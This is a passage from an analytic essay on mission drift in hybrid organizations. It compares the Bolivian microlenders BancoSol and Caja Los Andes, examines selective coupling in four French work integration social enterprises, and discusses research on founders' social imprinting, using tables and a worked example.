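Loan officers decide which applicants to visit, how much to offer them and what to do when a client misses a payment. A lender that abandons its poor clients does so largely through these decisions, few of which its directors see. Battilana and Dorado argue that a new kind of hybrid lasts only if its members share an identity that balances the two logics. They consider hiring and socialization, which means teaching newcomers the organization's values and ways of working, the most important early ways to create that identity. Their evidence is a comparison of BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, two Bolivian pioneers of commercial microfinance.

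### Two lenders with similar origins

Bolivia's economic policies of the mid-1980s left many people unemployed, and many of them started tiny businesses that ordinary banks wouldn't lend to. Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri (2016), in *Banco Solidario S.A.*, trace BancoSol to PRODEM, a foundation that the American nonprofit Accion and a group of Bolivian business leaders set up in 1986. PRODEM lent to groups, and a first loan was at most $50 for two months, at 2.5 percent interest a month if borrowed in dollars.

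By 1991 PRODEM was covering its costs, but demand for loans was growing by 50 percent and donors couldn't keep up. As a nonprofit, PRODEM could not legally take deposits or borrow in the money market, so it had to cut back its lending. Its board decided to start a bank that could do both. PRODEM gave the new bank six branches and $1.4 million of loans in return for 41 percent of the shares, and about half of PRODEM's staff moved to the bank. BancoSol opened in February 1992.

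Caja Los Andes opened in July 1995 and took over the loans and methods of a nonprofit called ProCredit. It was the first lender to use a new licence, the private financial fund, which Bolivia had created that year for institutions serving small borrowers. The licence let it take deposits from the public and see the supervisor's records of what borrowers already owed. The lender's main stated objective was to help people on lower incomes.

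Neither lender could recruit many experienced microfinance officers, because commercial microfinance was new. BancoSol employed former social workers and former bankers. Los Andes hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them itself. In her 2018 essay, Battilana calls hiring experienced people from either field the "specialized profiles" approach and the policy at Los Andes the "blank slate" approach.

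### How a common identity could prevent drift

Suppose a market trader misses two loan payments because her child has been ill. A loan officer who used to be a banker might insist on the money, since other clients will notice if he doesn't. A former social worker might give her more time, since she would have to sell her stock to pay. Each is following a habit that was good practice in their last job. A graduate in her first job has no such habit to defend. She has learned from the lender that repayment and the client's welfare both matter, and she follows its procedure for late payments.

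On a mixed staff, a disagreement about one trader can spread. Officers ask colleagues with the same background for support, and repeated disputes can divide the staff into rival groups. Battilana reports that she and Dorado found personal conflicts between former social workers, who stressed poor people's access to loans, and former bankers, who stressed profit. The mission drifts if the bankers win, and the lender struggles to make decisions if neither group does. A common identity would prevent both outcomes by keeping rival groups from forming.

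Experienced hires bring skills but also loyalties that may clash, while novices have to learn the whole job. Los Andes trained the graduates it hired to care about both the social mission and financial sustainability, but a fast-growing lender may not have time for this.

The argument also depends heavily on the trainers. A former social worker can compare what the lender asks of her with what she used to think was right. A novice has fewer standards of her own, so if her trainers come to care mainly about repayment, she will probably learn to do the same. Much of a loan officer's training covers appraising, approving and collecting loans, which are skills a manager can check every week. It is harder to check whether an officer treats poor applicants fairly. So even a training programme that gives equal time to both goals may produce officers who are better at the commercial one.

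### Conflict and crisis at BancoSol

BancoSol did well at first despite its mixed staff. In 1996 Gonzalez-Vega and colleagues wrote that it had more clients than any other microfinance organization in Latin America and few late payments. Its lending grew by almost 40 percent a year between 1992 and 1997. According to Caballero and colleagues, two-thirds of its early loan officers were women, and most of the officers had degrees in social science. BancoSol paid them about as much as a development charity would. Loan officers at commercial banks had similar salaries but earned more in total because of incentive payments.

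Between 1996 and 1998, consumer lenders in Bolivia began offering small traders unusually large loans. Their agents earned commission for lending more and gave little thought to how clients would repay. When the economy slowed in 1998, many borrowers could not repay their old or new debts. Some formed associations that marched against lenders and blockaded them.

BancoSol had problems too. Some of its best clients had left because they needed more than its group loans allowed, and about 30 percent of those who left cited trouble within their groups. In July 1999 it began offering its best clients individual loans of up to $30,000. The groups had done much of the screening, but with individual loans the advisers had to judge each borrower themselves. Kurt Koenigsfest, who became chief executive in April 2000, found that most advisers didn't know how to do this.

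This was a failure of training, but it had little to do with identity. An adviser who cared equally about both missions would still have approved bad loans if nobody had taught her to estimate a trader's income.

The crisis also divided the people who ran the bank into three camps, according to Caballero and colleagues. New shareholders, attracted by BancoSol's high returns, wanted to move up to small and medium-sized firms. Accion and the investor ProFund led a second group, which wanted to stay with very small businesses and offer them new products. A third group, led by activists in middle management, wanted to keep PRODEM's original formula.

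The activists sound much like the social workers in Battilana and Dorado's account. But the pressure to move upmarket came from shareholders, and no policy for hiring loan officers would have changed the shareholders' minds. The activists were also defending group lending as much as the mission. Group loans had served poor clients well in the early years, but by 2000 some groups were dividing the money very unequally, and many loans paid for things like vehicles instead of businesses.

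The board rejected the activists' plan and decided in July 2001 to keep serving very small businesses and to put long-term solvency ahead of short-term profit. This was probably the closest BancoSol came to openly changing whom it served, and its owners and directors made the decision.

### How BancoSol changed its hiring

Under Koenigsfest, the bank wanted a different kind of credit adviser. New recruits needed a degree in management, economics, commercial engineering or finance and at least a year of relevant experience. They also had to be sociable and good at winning clients. The bank trained its existing staff in financial analysis, credit risk and customer service. When the reforms damaged morale, it ran workshops with rope courses and team exercises to teach the new strategy and values.

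This was almost the opposite of hiring blank slates, yet BancoSol recovered. Its staff fell from 629 in 1999 to 503 in 2002, and the number of advisers from 242 to 159 in 2001, before both began to grow again. It wrote off almost $14 million of loans, about as much as its equity in 2000. The returns in the table below come from Caballero and colleagues, and the overdue shares are calculated from their figures for each lender's reserves.

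| | BancoSol, return on equity | Los Andes, return on equity | BancoSol, share of lending overdue | Los Andes, share of lending overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.7% | 15.1% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| 2003 | 13.3% | 15.5% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| 2004 | 20.9% | 12.4% | 4.2% | 3.1% |

The first row appears to strongly support Los Andes's policy. The gap in returns remains large even using another table in the same case study, which puts BancoSol's return for 2000 at about 4 percent. But the two lenders had nearly the same share of overdue loans, although one would expect a united staff to make better decisions about borrowers. BancoSol also spent less on administration relative to its assets, so quarrels among its staff had not made it unusually expensive to run. Part of the gap in profit may come from BancoSol's larger reserves for bad loans, which were 8.6 percent of its lending, compared with 6.0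 percent at Los Andes.

By 2004 BancoSol was more profitable than Los Andes, although a somewhat larger share of its loans was still overdue. One explanation is that hiring similar people can reduce conflict, whether or not they are inexperienced. Los Andes hired graduates without a previous career, and the reformed BancoSol hired graduates with commercial training. If similarity is what matters, Battilana and Dorado are right that a common identity is valuable, but hiring novices is only one way to create it. Alternatively, BancoSol may have recovered mainly because its credit controls and Bolivia's microfinance market had improved. It recovered while private financial funds as a group cut their overdue loans from 12.1 percent of lending in 2001 to 3.1 percent in 2004.

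### What two cases can establish

BancoSol and Los Andes faced the same economy and the same banking supervisor, but they differed in much more than their hiring. BancoSol opened first, so Los Andes could learn from its mistakes. BancoSol also opened 24 branches in its first three full years, which would have strained almost any training programme. Its ownership was less settled too. In 1997 a founding investor with a social purpose put its shares up for sale, and PRODEM reduced its stake and gave up its board seat because it was about to compete with BancoSol.

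The way Los Andes was organized makes it even harder to isolate the effect of hiring. Battilana explains that its units handled social and commercial work together and its incentives rewarded the combined job. An experienced banker might have behaved differently at Los Andes simply because it paid him for different results. Separating the effects of hiring and organization would require lenders that hired novices but kept social and commercial units and incentives separate, or lenders that hired specialists but combined the units and incentives.

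Caballero's data on two other Bolivian lenders allow a rough comparison. FIE, which also grew out of a nonprofit, earned a higher return on equity than Los Andes in all three years, at 17.6, 20.3 and 24.7 percent. Crediting Los Andes's results to its hiring policy would therefore require knowing how FIE recruited. PRODEM had kept about half of the staff it employed before BancoSol opened, and it earned 7.8 percent in 2000, much more than BancoSol. This is some evidence against the idea that BancoSol's trouble came from the staff it took over from PRODEM. However, PRODEM worked mostly in rural areas, where competition may have been weaker.

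Battilana and Dorado point to limits on how far hiring and socialization can reduce tension between logics. They claim that both are crucial early on but do not claim that they are enough, and the disputes among BancoSol's shareholders suggest that they are not.

### Whether the clients were still poor

Financial results and agreement among staff are poor measures of whether a lender has kept its social mission. A lender whose officers all agree could drift from its mission without anyone objecting, and open conflict may mean that someone is still defending poor clients. Testing Battilana and Dorado's view therefore requires comparing the two lenders' clients before and after their staff changed.

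Some of this information exists for BancoSol. Multiplying the number of advisers by the clients per adviser gives about 73,000 clients in 1999, 51,000 in 2002 and 66,000 in 2004. Average debt per client rose from about $1,130 in 1999 to $1,640 in 2004. The bank therefore recovered with fewer clients who owed more, which critics would see as a move upmarket. Progressive lending or the new housing and vehicle loans could explain it equally well.

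A survey that BancoSol developed with Accion's help is more informative, because it used the household income and expenses that advisers recorded when they assessed a loan. It classed 54.6 percent of clients as below the poverty line and 29.3 percent as more than 50 percent above it. Among new clients, 57.6 percent were below the line. If the bank had begun to recruit richer people, its new clients would probably have been less poor than its existing ones, but they were slightly poorer. The same pattern would appear if older clients had prospered, however, and without a similar survey from before the crisis nobody can tell whether the share of new clients who were poor had fallen.

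The bank also checked more than 9,000 people who had applied for loans in January 2000. By mid-2004, 41 percent had higher incomes and 28 percent had the same income, which leaves 31 percent worse off. The bank didn't compare them with similar people who had not borrowed, so these figures don't show whether the loans helped.

These data suggest that BancoSol still served many poor people after it began to prefer finance graduates. They can't show whether Los Andes's novices would have served poor people better. Finding that out would require the same survey of Los Andes's clients.

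### Organizations built on strong beliefs

The blank slate policy assumes that an organization can find people without strong commitments to either side. In *'God at Work'*, a study of the first Islamic bank in Germany, Gümüsay, Smets and Morris object that this is unrealistic if the commitments are religious. A bank can't screen applicants for the religious beliefs they grew up with, train them into a different faith, or expect them to be as flexible about their faith as about how they fill in a loan form. Their religious community may also hold them to its standards outside work.

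The objection applies most strongly to religious organizations, but it also applies to some extent elsewhere. A young graduate with no work experience may still have firm views about poverty or profit. BancoSol paid its advisers roughly what charities paid, and people who accept such pay when banks offer more are likely to care about the cause already. A hybrid that wanted only uncommitted recruits might have to pay more or turn away the applicants most eager to serve its mission.

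Gümüsay and colleagues mention another group of flexible staff, English and German banking lawyers at elite firms, who combined two national ways of working partly because their status protected them from outside demands. These lawyers were experienced, but they also shared a profession and wanted to close the same deals, whereas a banker and a social worker may disagree about what a loan is for.

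Battilana describes an American natural-foods chain that deliberately mixed its staff. In a 2014 study, the organizational scholar Marya Besharov found that some of the chain's frontline workers cared mainly about social goals, others cared mainly about commercial ones, and some managers believed in both. These managers eased conflicts and encouraged workers to attend voluntary training about the company's social aims, and the company favoured such managers for promotion. Over time, more workers came to identify with both sets of values. A blank slate policy therefore looks less necessary, provided that managers can speak for both sides. BancoSol's middle managers were poorly placed to do so because they included activists who defended one formula.

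Promotion can also reinforce a shared identity after people have joined. Battilana and two colleagues studied a large European cooperative bank where senior managers went through several years of training in the bank's social and commercial aims. One candidate for promotion had seen brilliant people fail because they hadn't embraced the bank's values enough. A policy like this can keep out managers who care only about profit. It can also reward people who are good at saying the right things, so the bank would need to look at how candidates had treated customers.

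### Later evidence and the two lenders since

Later research somewhat supports the idea that culture matters, though it doesn't single out novices. Pinz (2024), in *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations*, compared seven Peruvian and seven Bolivian nonprofit microfinance lenders and proposed that organizational culture was a main influence on their stability. Fourteen cases are much better evidence than two, but a strong culture may also be easier to maintain at a stable lender, so this kind of comparison can't easily establish which came first.

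The choice of cases is another problem. *The Failure of Hybrid Organizations* (2021), a study of the Zambian lender CETZAM, argues that research on microfinance consists mostly of success stories, so researchers may have missed lenders that trained novices carefully and still collapsed.

Hiring choices may also result from commercial pressure. *Ideological Purity vs. Hybridization Trade-Off*, a study of how Turkish Islamic banks recruit branch managers, predicts that religiously strict banks will be especially tempted to hire from conventional banks when their results fall short of their aspirations. BancoSol likewise turned to finance graduates after its results had collapsed. A lender can adopt a careful hiring policy in good years and abandon it in the first bad one, so the policy can protect the mission only if someone is willing to uphold it when results are poor.

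Both Bolivian lenders later moved well beyond their original businesses. In January 2005 Los Andes became a full bank, Banco Los Andes ProCredit, within an international network of 18 institutions. By the middle of that year it had close to 800 staff and offered loans from $50 for the smallest businesses to $750,000 for medium-sized ones. Battilana still told Gibson in 2013 that Los Andes was a good example of a hybrid, but her evidence for its hybrid culture comes from the late 1990s and early 2000s.

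BancoSol now has more than a million customers, according to Financial Alliance for Women's *New Member Spotlight*, and still describes its strategy as developing very small businesses. Its main legal purpose is the broader one of providing financial services to the general public, according to a BancoSol prospectus for social bonds. That wording partly reflects its type of banking licence, and would allow the bank to keep serving poor clients or to stop.

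## The view that hybrids last by combining whole practices from each side

Battilana and Dorado recommend that hybrids hire people with no loyalty to either business or charity. Pache and Santos (2010), in *Inside the hybrid organization*, argue that such a hybrid still has to satisfy funders, clients and public agencies, who do have these loyalties and will go on expecting different things of it. They studied work integration social enterprises (WISEs) in France and concluded that a hybrid can last by taking some practices whole from the social side and others whole from the commercial side. The journal version, *Inside the hybrid organization* (2013), calls this selective coupling.

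### Three ways to handle one practice

Suppose an organization hires jobless people at several sites to recycle washing machines and other appliances. Its industrial partners want every site to follow the same operating procedures. Two or three partners may jointly call for tenders in one region, and four or five sites then have to bid together and offer similar quality. Social workers and local officials want each site to set its own procedures, because the jobless people, the employers and the housing differ from town to town.

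Decoupling means adopting a practice formally while doing something else in daily work. SOCYCLE, a French appliance recycler with 48 sites, had written procedures for all of them, but the sites did not always apply them. (All the organizations' names are pseudonyms.)

A compromise changes a practice so that it partly satisfies both sides. TEMPORG, a temporary work agency with 23 sites, standardized its accounting, training, IT and personnel procedures but let each site set its own prices and sales methods.

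An organization that uses selective coupling fully adopts what one side wants on some practices and what the other side wants on others. BUSITECH, a computer recycler, had no common procedures, as the social side preferred, but ran every site as a for-profit company, as the commercial side preferred. Researchers can recognize selective coupling only by looking at several practices together, because anyone who looked at BUSITECH's procedures alone would conclude that it had simply followed the social side's preferences.

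Telling the three apart also takes close observation. ESSEC Knowledge's *Multiple Logics, One Goal?*, a summary from the business school where Pache works, illustrates selective coupling with a WISE that standardized its operations nationwide. The example's other details match SOCYCLE, where some standard procedures existed only on paper.

### Why the alternatives are costly

Decoupling works as long as nobody checks whether an organization does what it claims. Earlier studies found companies using it for ethics codes, equal opportunity policies and executives' pay plans. But a WISE deals with the same employment office, funders and clients year after year, and one of them will eventually see how a site actually works. People who discover one pretence may doubt the practices that the organization does follow. Decoupling also takes work, since someone has to write manuals and reports that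 nobody uses.

Compromise is more honest than decoupling, but the organization has to invent a practice and persuade both sides to accept it. SOCYCLE ran some sites as nonprofits and others as companies, so it had to meet the administrative requirements of both. Nonprofit shareholders held 59 percent of TEMPORG and private investors 41 percent, and its leaders had to spend time calming tensions between them. Each side may still feel that it got too little, and ESSEC Knowledge warns that both decoupling and compromise risk pleasing nobody. For example, a foundation that gives only to nonprofits won't give a partial grant to an organization that is only partly nonprofit.

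A new hybrid may have no established model to follow, but Pache and Santos point out that it can still borrow whole practices from each side. People already know how to run these practices, and outsiders know what they mean.

Whole practices may also be easier to defend against gradual change. When SOCYCLE's leaders discussed inviting private investors into its for-profit sites, activists from its early days objected that the organization was deviating from its mission, though the leader who described the dispute thought private money was only a means to the same end. The proposed change was obvious because nonprofits had owned every site until then. Under a compromise such as TEMPORG's, the nonprofits' stake could shrink by a few percentage points at a time, and no single sale of shares would look important until they had lost their majority.

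### A field that agreed on its goal

French social workers set up the first work integration social enterprises (WISEs) at the end of the 1970s, frustrated that help with health, housing or poverty did not get people into work. By 2007 there were 1,098. The average one had revenue of about €1 million, 80 percent of it from sales, and the equivalent of 24 full-time staff. Fifteen of the 24 were formerly jobless people on contracts of up to two years, who received training, close supervision and counselling.

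These workers were less productive than ordinary employees and needed more supervision, so the state paid €9,681 for each of them. For the average WISE this came to about €145,000, or almost 15 percent of its revenue. Temporary work agencies instead received €51,000 to employ a counsellor for every 12 workers.

To receive the subsidy, a WISE needed accreditation from the local office of the Ministry of Work. A commission that included local politicians, trade unions and the regional union of WISEs advised the office on each application. The state could expel a WISE that neglected its social obligations, and the National Agency for Employment decided which jobless people a WISE could hire.

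Everyone Pache and Santos interviewed said the field's goal was to get long-term unemployed people back into the job market, even though one of its logics puts social needs first and the other puts profit first. Some had heard rumours of WISEs run for profit, but nobody could name one. Pache and Santos attribute this agreement to the state's power to expel WISEs from the field. One expert also attributed it to low productivity and high staff turnover, which made it hard to get rich from a WISE. The agreement may have been somewhat weaker than it sounded, because people whose accreditation depends on a goal have a reason to tell interviewers that they share it.

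The two sides disagreed much more about methods. The social side wanted autonomous nonprofit sites with volunteers and local boards, while the commercial side wanted centrally controlled companies with paid staff and a single brand. In 2008 this division led to a bitter contest for the board of the national federation. The social workers who had led it since its founding lost to younger professionals with more commercial views.

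Pache and Santos treat agreement on the goal as a condition for their result. A hybrid can divide up practices with little conflict if nobody disputes what the organization is for. This condition often fails elsewhere, as it did at Compartamos. No authority was prepared to close Compartamos if it moved to richer borrowers, so its owners and critics had to argue about its purpose among themselves.

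Even in France, the state's control left room for drift. One expert said that every WISE had occasionally hired people who didn't need its help, though the employment agency prevented this from becoming systematic. The agency could do less about a WISE that chose the most employable people from its list. The subsidy was the same for each worker, so someone who needed twice as much supervision brought in no extra money. A manager at SOCYCLE feared that his organization might one day start turning away people it saw no hope of helping. *Selective Regulator Decoupling and Organizations' Strategic Responses* argues that conflicting pressures and internal divisions can also lead regulators to enforce their standards properly against some organizations but not others.

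### What the four organizations did

Pache and Santos chose four WISEs that had tried to expand nationally, because expansion forces an organization to settle how it will run its sites. Two were recyclers and two were temporary work agencies. In each pair, one had founders from the social sector and the other had founders from a multinational company. During 2007 and 2008, Pache and Santos conducted 62 interviews, 48 about the four organizations and 14 with experts on the field, and spent two to five days at each organization.

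They compared ten practices: how the sites were organized, their legal status, who owned them, where profits went, whether local people helped govern them, the brand, operating procedures, central monitoring, membership in professional federations, and the use of volunteers. Three organizations required all their sites to join both the social federation and the trade association of their industry. The working paper counts these memberships on both sides, so some of its totals add up to eleven practices. Its text also lists nine social practices for BUSITECH, but its tables show six. The table below is based on the paper's tables and counts each practice once.

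| Organization | Founders | Wholly social | Wholly commercial | Both in full | Decoupled or compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCYCLE | Social sector | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| TEMPORG | Social sector | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| BUSITECH | Business | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| WORK&CO | Business | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 17 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Thirty of the 40 practices were therefore intact, and 27 of those came from only one side. SOCYCLE, for instance, gave its sites autonomy, local boards and nonprofit owners. It also gave them a common name and a central office of 14 people. Each site paid 3 percent of its turnover toward central monitoring.

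The tables list three of the ten altered practices as decoupled and the other seven as compromises. Pache and Santos call decoupling marginal, which is fair for 3 practices in 40, but three of the four organizations decoupled something. SOCYCLE decoupled its procedures, and BUSITECH's sites shared a name but not a visual identity. WORK&CO, the second temporary work agency, announced that it would not distribute profits but occasionally did.

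The count also somewhat exaggerates how often leaders rejected a compromise. A single site has to be either a nonprofit or a company, so an organization that wants the same legal status everywhere must adopt one side's practice in full. Joining two federations was hardly a dilemma, since an organization could satisfy both by paying two fees.

Other research suggests that hybrids often mix these responses. *How hybrid organizations respond to institutional complexity*, an interview study of five Norwegian social enterprises, found that they used decoupling for some demands and selective coupling for others. They took on the demands of the public sector, which they relied on for money and acceptance. Misangyi (2016), who compared 28 business facilities that had adopted an environmental management programme, also expects that where several logics compete, organizations will follow some practices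 and only claim to follow others. Mair and colleagues found selective coupling, along with open defiance and innovation, in one of the two types of social enterprise they identified.

### Why business founders adopted social practices

The two work integration social enterprises (WISEs) with business founders took 11 of their 20 practices wholly from the social side and only 2 wholly from the commercial side, though one might expect people from a multinational company to run a WISE like a business. The two with founders from the social sector took 6 from the social side and 8 from the commercial side.

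Pache and Santos attribute this to how much people in the field trusted each founder. Two training managers at a multinational temporary work agency started WORK&CO, partly as a strategic opportunity for their employer and partly because they believed in the work. Social organizations assumed they had come for the money, and local officials told them not to bother applying for accreditation. They had considered creating wholly owned subsidiaries, but the regional union of WISEs reacted badly. They then adopted what one of them called a "chameleon tactic", buying minority stakes in independent local companies, with respected social organizations as partners, and giving these companies no common brand or procedures.

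The founders of BUSITECH, retired employees of a multinational computer company, met similar suspicion. The accreditation commission rejected their first application for a site in Bordeaux, and their second succeeded only with the regional prefect's help. In Paris, an alliance with a well-known social organization persuaded the commission to accept them.

Nobody questioned the motives of SOCYCLE, whose founders came from a prominent international charity. TEMPORG belonged to a group founded by two pioneers of work integration and could run its sites as branches of a for-profit company without losing the social sector's support.

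The published version of *Inside the hybrid organization* calls the behaviour of the business founders a "Trojan horse" pattern. The name suggests a hidden commercial aim, but founders who adopt social practices to win acceptance may also sincerely want to help jobless people. Still, an organization's most visible practices may not reflect its priorities. A WISE with business founders may look more devoted to its mission than one with social founders because it has a greater need to win acceptance.

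Simply counting practices has a related weakness, because it gives a shared logo as much weight as the use of profits. The two organizations with social founders paid no profits to private owners, while the two with business founders occasionally distributed profits. Nonprofits owned BUSITECH's sites, so its money may have stayed with people committed to the mission. Private shareholders held a slight majority of WORK&CO, and its coordinator worried that the parent company's managers in Zurich and Chicago would one day ask for a return. The organizations with business founders had more social practices overall, but they were arguably less social in their use of profits, which is the practice closest to the usual meaning of mission drift.

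Size could also explain part of the pattern. SOCYCLE had 48 sites and TEMPORG had 23, while the other two had five each, and a common brand and a monitoring office are more useful to a large network. SOCYCLE set up its central controls very early to protect its model as it grew, so size probably isn't the whole explanation. But the study covered only two organizations of each kind, and in both pairs the one with social founders was much larger, so the effects of trust and size are hard to separate.

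### Whether this kept the organizations alive

All four organizations had survived for more than 11 years and did better than the average WISE in revenue, recent growth and the number of jobless people employed. Pache and Santos conclude that combining whole practices is a viable way to run a hybrid. They don't claim to have shown that it works better than the alternatives, which would require tracking the survival and results of many organizations.

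Studying only survivors makes it hard to show that combining whole practices helps hybrids last. A WISE that combined whole practices and went bankrupt in 1998 could not have entered the sample. Neither could one that collapsed because its compromises pleased nobody, though that case would have supported the argument. Another successful case would help less than knowing how failed hybrids, such as the British employer of homeless people Aspire, divided up their practices.

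The comparison with the average WISE is also less impressive than it first appears, because organizations that have expanded nationally will employ more people. Comparing the number of employees per site gives a different result.

| Organization | Jobless people employed | Sites | Per site | Average WISE in the same industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCYCLE | 800 | 48 | 17 | 15 |
| TEMPORG | 700 | 23 | 30 | 35 |
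| BUSITECH | 30 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| WORK&CO | 170 | 5 | 34 | 35 |

If most WISEs had only one site, the sites of these four organizations were mostly about average in size, and BUSITECH's were small. Their advantage was having many sites, which is a real achievement for organizations that want to help more people. Selective coupling may have made this possible by winning both political support and large commercial clients. But having many sites doesn't show that each one worked better because its parent combined whole practices. WORK&CO's record also raises doubt because, according to the working paper, it had launched ten local companies by 1996 but had only five sites listed for 2007, with no explanation of what happened to the others.

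Combining both logics in one organization can also fail because its leaders can't work together. Milanez (2025) describes a hybrid that created a second organization to separate decision-makers who were feuding over its social and commercial sides. One organization then focused on social results, and the other earned money for both. In France the state had already settled the goal, which may have made disagreements about practices less personal.

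### Whether it preserved the mission

Pache and Santos report that 80 percent of the practices in use in 2007 were similar to those each organization used when it began to expand. This suggests that the combinations were lasting arrangements and not stages on the way to becoming ordinary businesses. But the working paper doesn't list which practices changed. Eight changes out of 40 would matter little if they went in different directions, but could amount to considerable drift if all eight were toward commercial practices. Interviewees were also recalling choices from as long ago as 1988, although Pache and Santos could check some of their accounts against annual reports and press articles.

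The mission could have drifted even if all ten practices had stayed the same. A work integration social enterprise could keep the same owners, local board and volunteers but hire people who were easier to train, or give its workers less counselling when orders were heavy. Neither change would show up in the ten practices.

The number of people employed doesn't settle the matter either, because a WISE exists to get people into other jobs. The working paper gives no figures on how many workers found permanent work after their two years. Those figures would also need to account for who joined, since a WISE could raise its success rate by picking applicants who would have found work anyway. A fair comparison would follow people with similar schooling and time unemployed who joined the same WISE in different years. *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana, Sengul and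 colleagues, 2015) used several years of data on French WISEs, but to study how an early emphasis on the social mission affects productivity.

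## The view that an early social emphasis helps the mission at an economic cost

The founders of a WISE influence it long before its practices are settled. They decide whether to hire a social worker or a salesperson first, and people who join later learn the organization's priorities from such choices. In their 2015 study of French WISEs, Battilana and colleagues call a founding team's early emphasis on the social mission social imprinting. They argue that social imprinting directly improves a WISE's social performance but also makes the WISE less productive, which then harms its social performance. Their panel data from 2003 to 2007 fit both predictions.

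People who expect mission drift usually worry that commercial success will lead an organization away from its mission. If Battilana and colleagues are right, commercial weakness can also damage the mission, even when everyone remains loyal to it.

### Why the mission needs productive work

A WISE's workers divide their time between production and sessions with social workers. As Battilana explains in her 2018 essay, the social workers help them deal with health and housing problems, write CVs and develop the social skills they need to keep a job. A founding team that cares a great deal about this help will probably set aside more time for it.

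The average WISE has 15 workers. If each spends three hours a week with a social worker, the WISE loses 45 hours of production a week, more than one full-time job at 35 hours a week. It may lose more if its founders also turn down rushed orders or refuse to dismiss slow workers.

Lower productivity then hurts the workers in two ways. A WISE that sells less has less money for social workers. It also has less work to train people on; a recycling workshop with no washing machines to repair can't teach anyone to repair them. Battilana points out that production work gives workers the technical and professional experience they will need to find a job elsewhere.

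Some social choices cost money only briefly. Battilana describes Avante, a Brazilian microfinance provider whose borrowers defaulted more often than it had expected. Its managers accepted lower profits instead of raising interest rates to cover the losses. They expected new mobile technology to make the business more profitable within months, and it did. An organization without reserves or a promising new product might not have survived the months of lower profits.

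### Adding the direct and indirect effects

The following example uses invented numbers. Let I be the strength of the founders' social emphasis on a scale from 0 to 10, Q the sales per worker in thousands of euros, and S the percentage of workers who find a lasting job. Suppose that

Q = 40 − 2I

S = 10 + 3I + 0.5Q

One more point of emphasis (I) directly raises S by 3 percentage points. It also lowers productivity (Q) by 2 units, and each lost unit lowers S by 0.5 points, so the indirect effect is −1 and the net effect is 3 − 1 = 2 points. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the same result, S = 30 + 2I.

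More generally, if an early social emphasis directly adds c to social performance but lowers productivity by a, and each unit of productivity adds b to social performance, the net effect is c − ab, which can be positive, zero or negative.

| Direct effect (c) | Productivity lost (a) | Value of each unit of productivity (b) | Indirect effect (−ab) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | +2 |
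| +3 | 2 | 1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| +3 | 4 | 1.5 | −6 | −3 |

All three rows have a positive direct effect and a negative indirect effect, the pattern Battilana and colleagues report. Founders therefore can't tell from the pattern alone whether stressing the mission helps their workers overall. They also need to know the sizes of the effects and how precisely they are estimated. In the first row, if a could plausibly lie between 1 and 3 and b between 0.2 and 0.8, the indirect effect could range from −0.2 to −2.4.

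The direct effect is also easy to mistake for the total effect. A statistical model that holds productivity constant compares WISEs that have equal sales per worker but whose founders put different emphasis on the mission. In the first row, it would estimate a gain of 3, but founders who stressed the mission more would gain only 2 because their productivity would fall.

A straight-line model can't hold at the extremes either, because it implies that if a little more social emphasis helps, a lot more must help too. For example, a WISE whose workers spent all week in counselling would produce nothing to sell.

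### An earlier and more optimistic version

Three years earlier, *Combining Social Welfare and Market Logics* (Battilana, Pache and colleagues, 2012) had offered a different account of French WISEs over the same years. It argued that WISEs that invest more in their social mission perform better socially, and that social imprinting and productivity both make this investment more effective. Its results also matched its predictions, and it concluded that hybrids can benefit from synergies between the two logics.

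The two accounts are compatible. Let V be investment in the social mission, and suppose that

S = V(k + gI + hQ)

where k, g and h are positive numbers. Founders' emphasis and productivity both increase what each euro of investment achieves, as in the 2012 paper. Now add the 2015 claim that emphasis reduces productivity, so that Q = q − aI. Then

S = V(k + hq + (g − ah)I)

Imprinting helps overall if g is greater than ah. Socially minded founders get more out of each euro spent on the mission, but they lose part of that gain because their WISEs are less productive.

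Still, the change of model is a reason for some caution. Researchers who know a set of data well can often find more than one theory that fits it, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about organizations they haven't studied. A panel from later years or from another country would be a stronger test of the 2015 model.

### Whether the founders' emphasis is the cause

The emphasis of a WISE's founding team stayed fixed between 2003 and 2007, even if its sales and staff changed, so researchers can't measure the effect of imprinting by comparing a WISE with itself in different years. They have to compare WISEs that had different founders, and these may also differ in other ways.

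Work integration social enterprises (WISEs) whose founders have a stronger social emphasis may hire people who are less likely to find work on their own. Suppose 50 percent of the people one WISE hires would have found work without help, and 60 percent find it after their time there. At a second WISE, whose founders have a stronger social emphasis, the figures are 10 and 30 percent. The second WISE has half the placement rate, but it has helped twice the share of its workers into jobs they wouldn't otherwise have had. Its workers probably also need more supervision, which would lower its sales per worker.

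A researcher who ignored these differences would see low productivity and low placement together and might conclude that one caused the other, when both came partly from hiring people who were harder to employ. The estimate would exaggerate how much productivity matters to the mission and would probably understate the direct benefit of imprinting. The productivity loss would still be real, and the founders' emphasis would still have caused it if that was why they hired these workers. The researcher's mistake would be treating the low placement rate as poor social performance. French WISEs had less freedom in hiring than this example assumes, since they chose only among people whom the employment agency had approved.

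Location raises a similar problem. Founders who care most about unemployment may start a WISE in a town where a factory has closed. Customers there have less money and employers have fewer vacancies, so both productivity and placement will be low however the founders run the organization. Comparing WISEs in the same town and industry would remove much of the effect of location.

The panel could be more useful for studying the link between productivity and social performance, since both change from year to year. A researcher could check whether the same WISE places more workers after a productive year. Even this comparison could mislead if a local boom brought the WISE more orders and also led other firms to hire.

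The panel also leaves out WISEs that closed before 2003. The socially imprinted WISEs that remained may have been unusually good at coping with the economic cost of imprinting, in which case the data understate that cost.

Performing well is also different from resisting drift. Suppose a socially imprinted WISE places 50 percent of its workers in one year and 45 percent five years later, while an otherwise similar WISE goes from 40 to 35 percent. The imprinted one does better in both years, but both have fallen by five percentage points. To show that imprinting protects a mission, researchers would need to find that the gap widens as organizations age, or at least that imprinted organizations change their priorities less. Battilana and colleagues set out to explain social performance, so their finding is better evidence that founders affect it than that founders' influence prevents drift.

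### Separate jobs and spaces of negotiation

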